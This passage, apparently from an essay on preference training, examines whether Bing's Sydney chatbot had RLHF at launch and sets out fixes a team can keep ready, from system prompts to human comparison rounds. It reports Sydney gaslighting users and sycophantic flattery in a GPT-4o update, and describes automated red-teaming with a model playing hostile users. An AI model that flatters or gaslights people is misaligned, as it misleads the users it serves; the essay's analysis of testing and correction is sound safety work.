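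Branwen also examined Sarah Bird's detailed description of the safety work. Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, mentioned fine-tuning and automatic tests but not RLHF. The omission is weak evidence, since another commenter pointed out that many researchers also use "fine-tuning" to mean reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training. That supports the idea that the release was rushed, but the missing training could have been of any kind.

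Branwen considered his conjecture confirmed after Microsoft announced that Bing ran on GPT-4, but the announcement did not confirm how Microsoft or OpenAI had trained the model.

Later statements by Microsoft staff support different conclusions. On 1 March 2023, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Some version therefore had RLHF within weeks of the launch, and Branwen took the wording as a hint that earlier versions had not. A New Yorker article based largely on Microsoft sources then reported that hundreds of workers had compared pairs of responses from Microsoft's version of GPT-4 as part of RLHF. If they did so before the launch, the conjecture is wrong. Branwen suspected that the work came afterwards, but said he couldn't reconcile the accounts.

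In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, Parakhin said his team had put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality, and had learned that a chatbot should be polite but slightly edgy to draw people in. He also said the first Sydney, released in India, used an older model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and that people there had already complained of the chatbot gaslighting them. Some of the trouble may therefore have come from the personality Microsoft wanted, since RLHF can train a model towards a badly chosen personality as well as a good one. Hubinger raised another possibility in his post, that such faults are harder to remove from more capable models.

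The first public version probably had less preference training than ChatGPT, but none of these sources establishes that it had none.

### What to have ready

Whatever the truth about Bing, a company can't start an RLHF pipeline on the day it discovers that it needs one. The available fixes depend on what already exists:

| Fix | Time | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes to hours | A flattery test, and a way to change the prompt without a new release |
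| Limit on conversation length | Hours | Tests at several lengths |
| Output filter | Hours to a day | A filter whose error rates the team has measured |
| Previous model | About a day, for OpenAI | A saved copy that works with the current software |
| SFT on 300 examples | Three to five days | Tested code, and agreement on what an honest reply looks like |
| AI-labelled comparisons | Three to five days | Varied prompts, a judge checked against people, and tested code |
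| New human comparisons | About four weeks for the first round | Trained labellers, instructions, golden examples and a tested training loop |

The evaluation set should come first, because every fix depends on it and building it takes only a few days. It should cover faults the model doesn't have yet, such as sycophancy, whose risks OpenAI had discussed for some time before the GPT-4o update.

Labellers are the most expensive part to keep ready. A small group working a few hours each month can stay familiar with the instructions and supply fresh comparisons, and the team can add people when it needs a full round of comparisons. The training loop also needs regular use, such as a monthly run on a small model, so that the team can find out whether a software update has broken the reward calculation before anyone depends on it.

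Full RLHF is the wrong tool when a simpler change corrects the cause. If the previous version was fine, the team should restore it and find out which change caused the fault. If the rule is exact, such as never revealing a customer's account number, ordinary software should enforce it, because RLHF can make a response less likely but can't rule it out. If the company's policy changes every week, a system prompt can be updated in time, but retraining a reward model takes too long. RLHF is also a poor choice when the available labellers like the fault. If they enjoy flattery, for example, another 50,000 of their comparisons would train the model to flatter more skilfully.

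### Whether AI feedback makes the two-month option obsolete

For flattery about facts, a team largely doesn't need to keep labellers or wait two months for them, because a model judge can label 50,000 comparisons in hours. A judge that doesn't see the user's opinion can produce useful labels for a few hundred dollars, and most teams should try this before buying human comparisons.

Slow labelling did not cause OpenAI's or Microsoft's trouble. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had written a test for it that could stop a release. An AI judge would have helped only if somebody had set it to check for flattery. The clearest warning came from people who had used the model and felt something was wrong.

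Microsoft had automated much of its testing before the launch. A language model played hostile users in thousands of conversations, and a second automated step labelled the results using guidelines that experts had helped refine. The tests did not reveal how the chatbot behaved in long conversations with real people. Parakhin later wrote that the automated attacks were less creative than users and could not replace them. He also said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a complaint of this kind, although the post from India had been on Microsoft's own forum for months.

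These cases are good evidence that people need to test a model, but they don't show that human comparisons train a better one, because neither company compared human labels with AI labels. AI judges have also improved since 2023. The two-month option still makes sense for questions on which an AI judge's labels keep differing from those of careful human labellers, such as how bluntly to criticise someone's first novel. A team can have people label a few thousand of these comparisons and use the AI judge for the rest.
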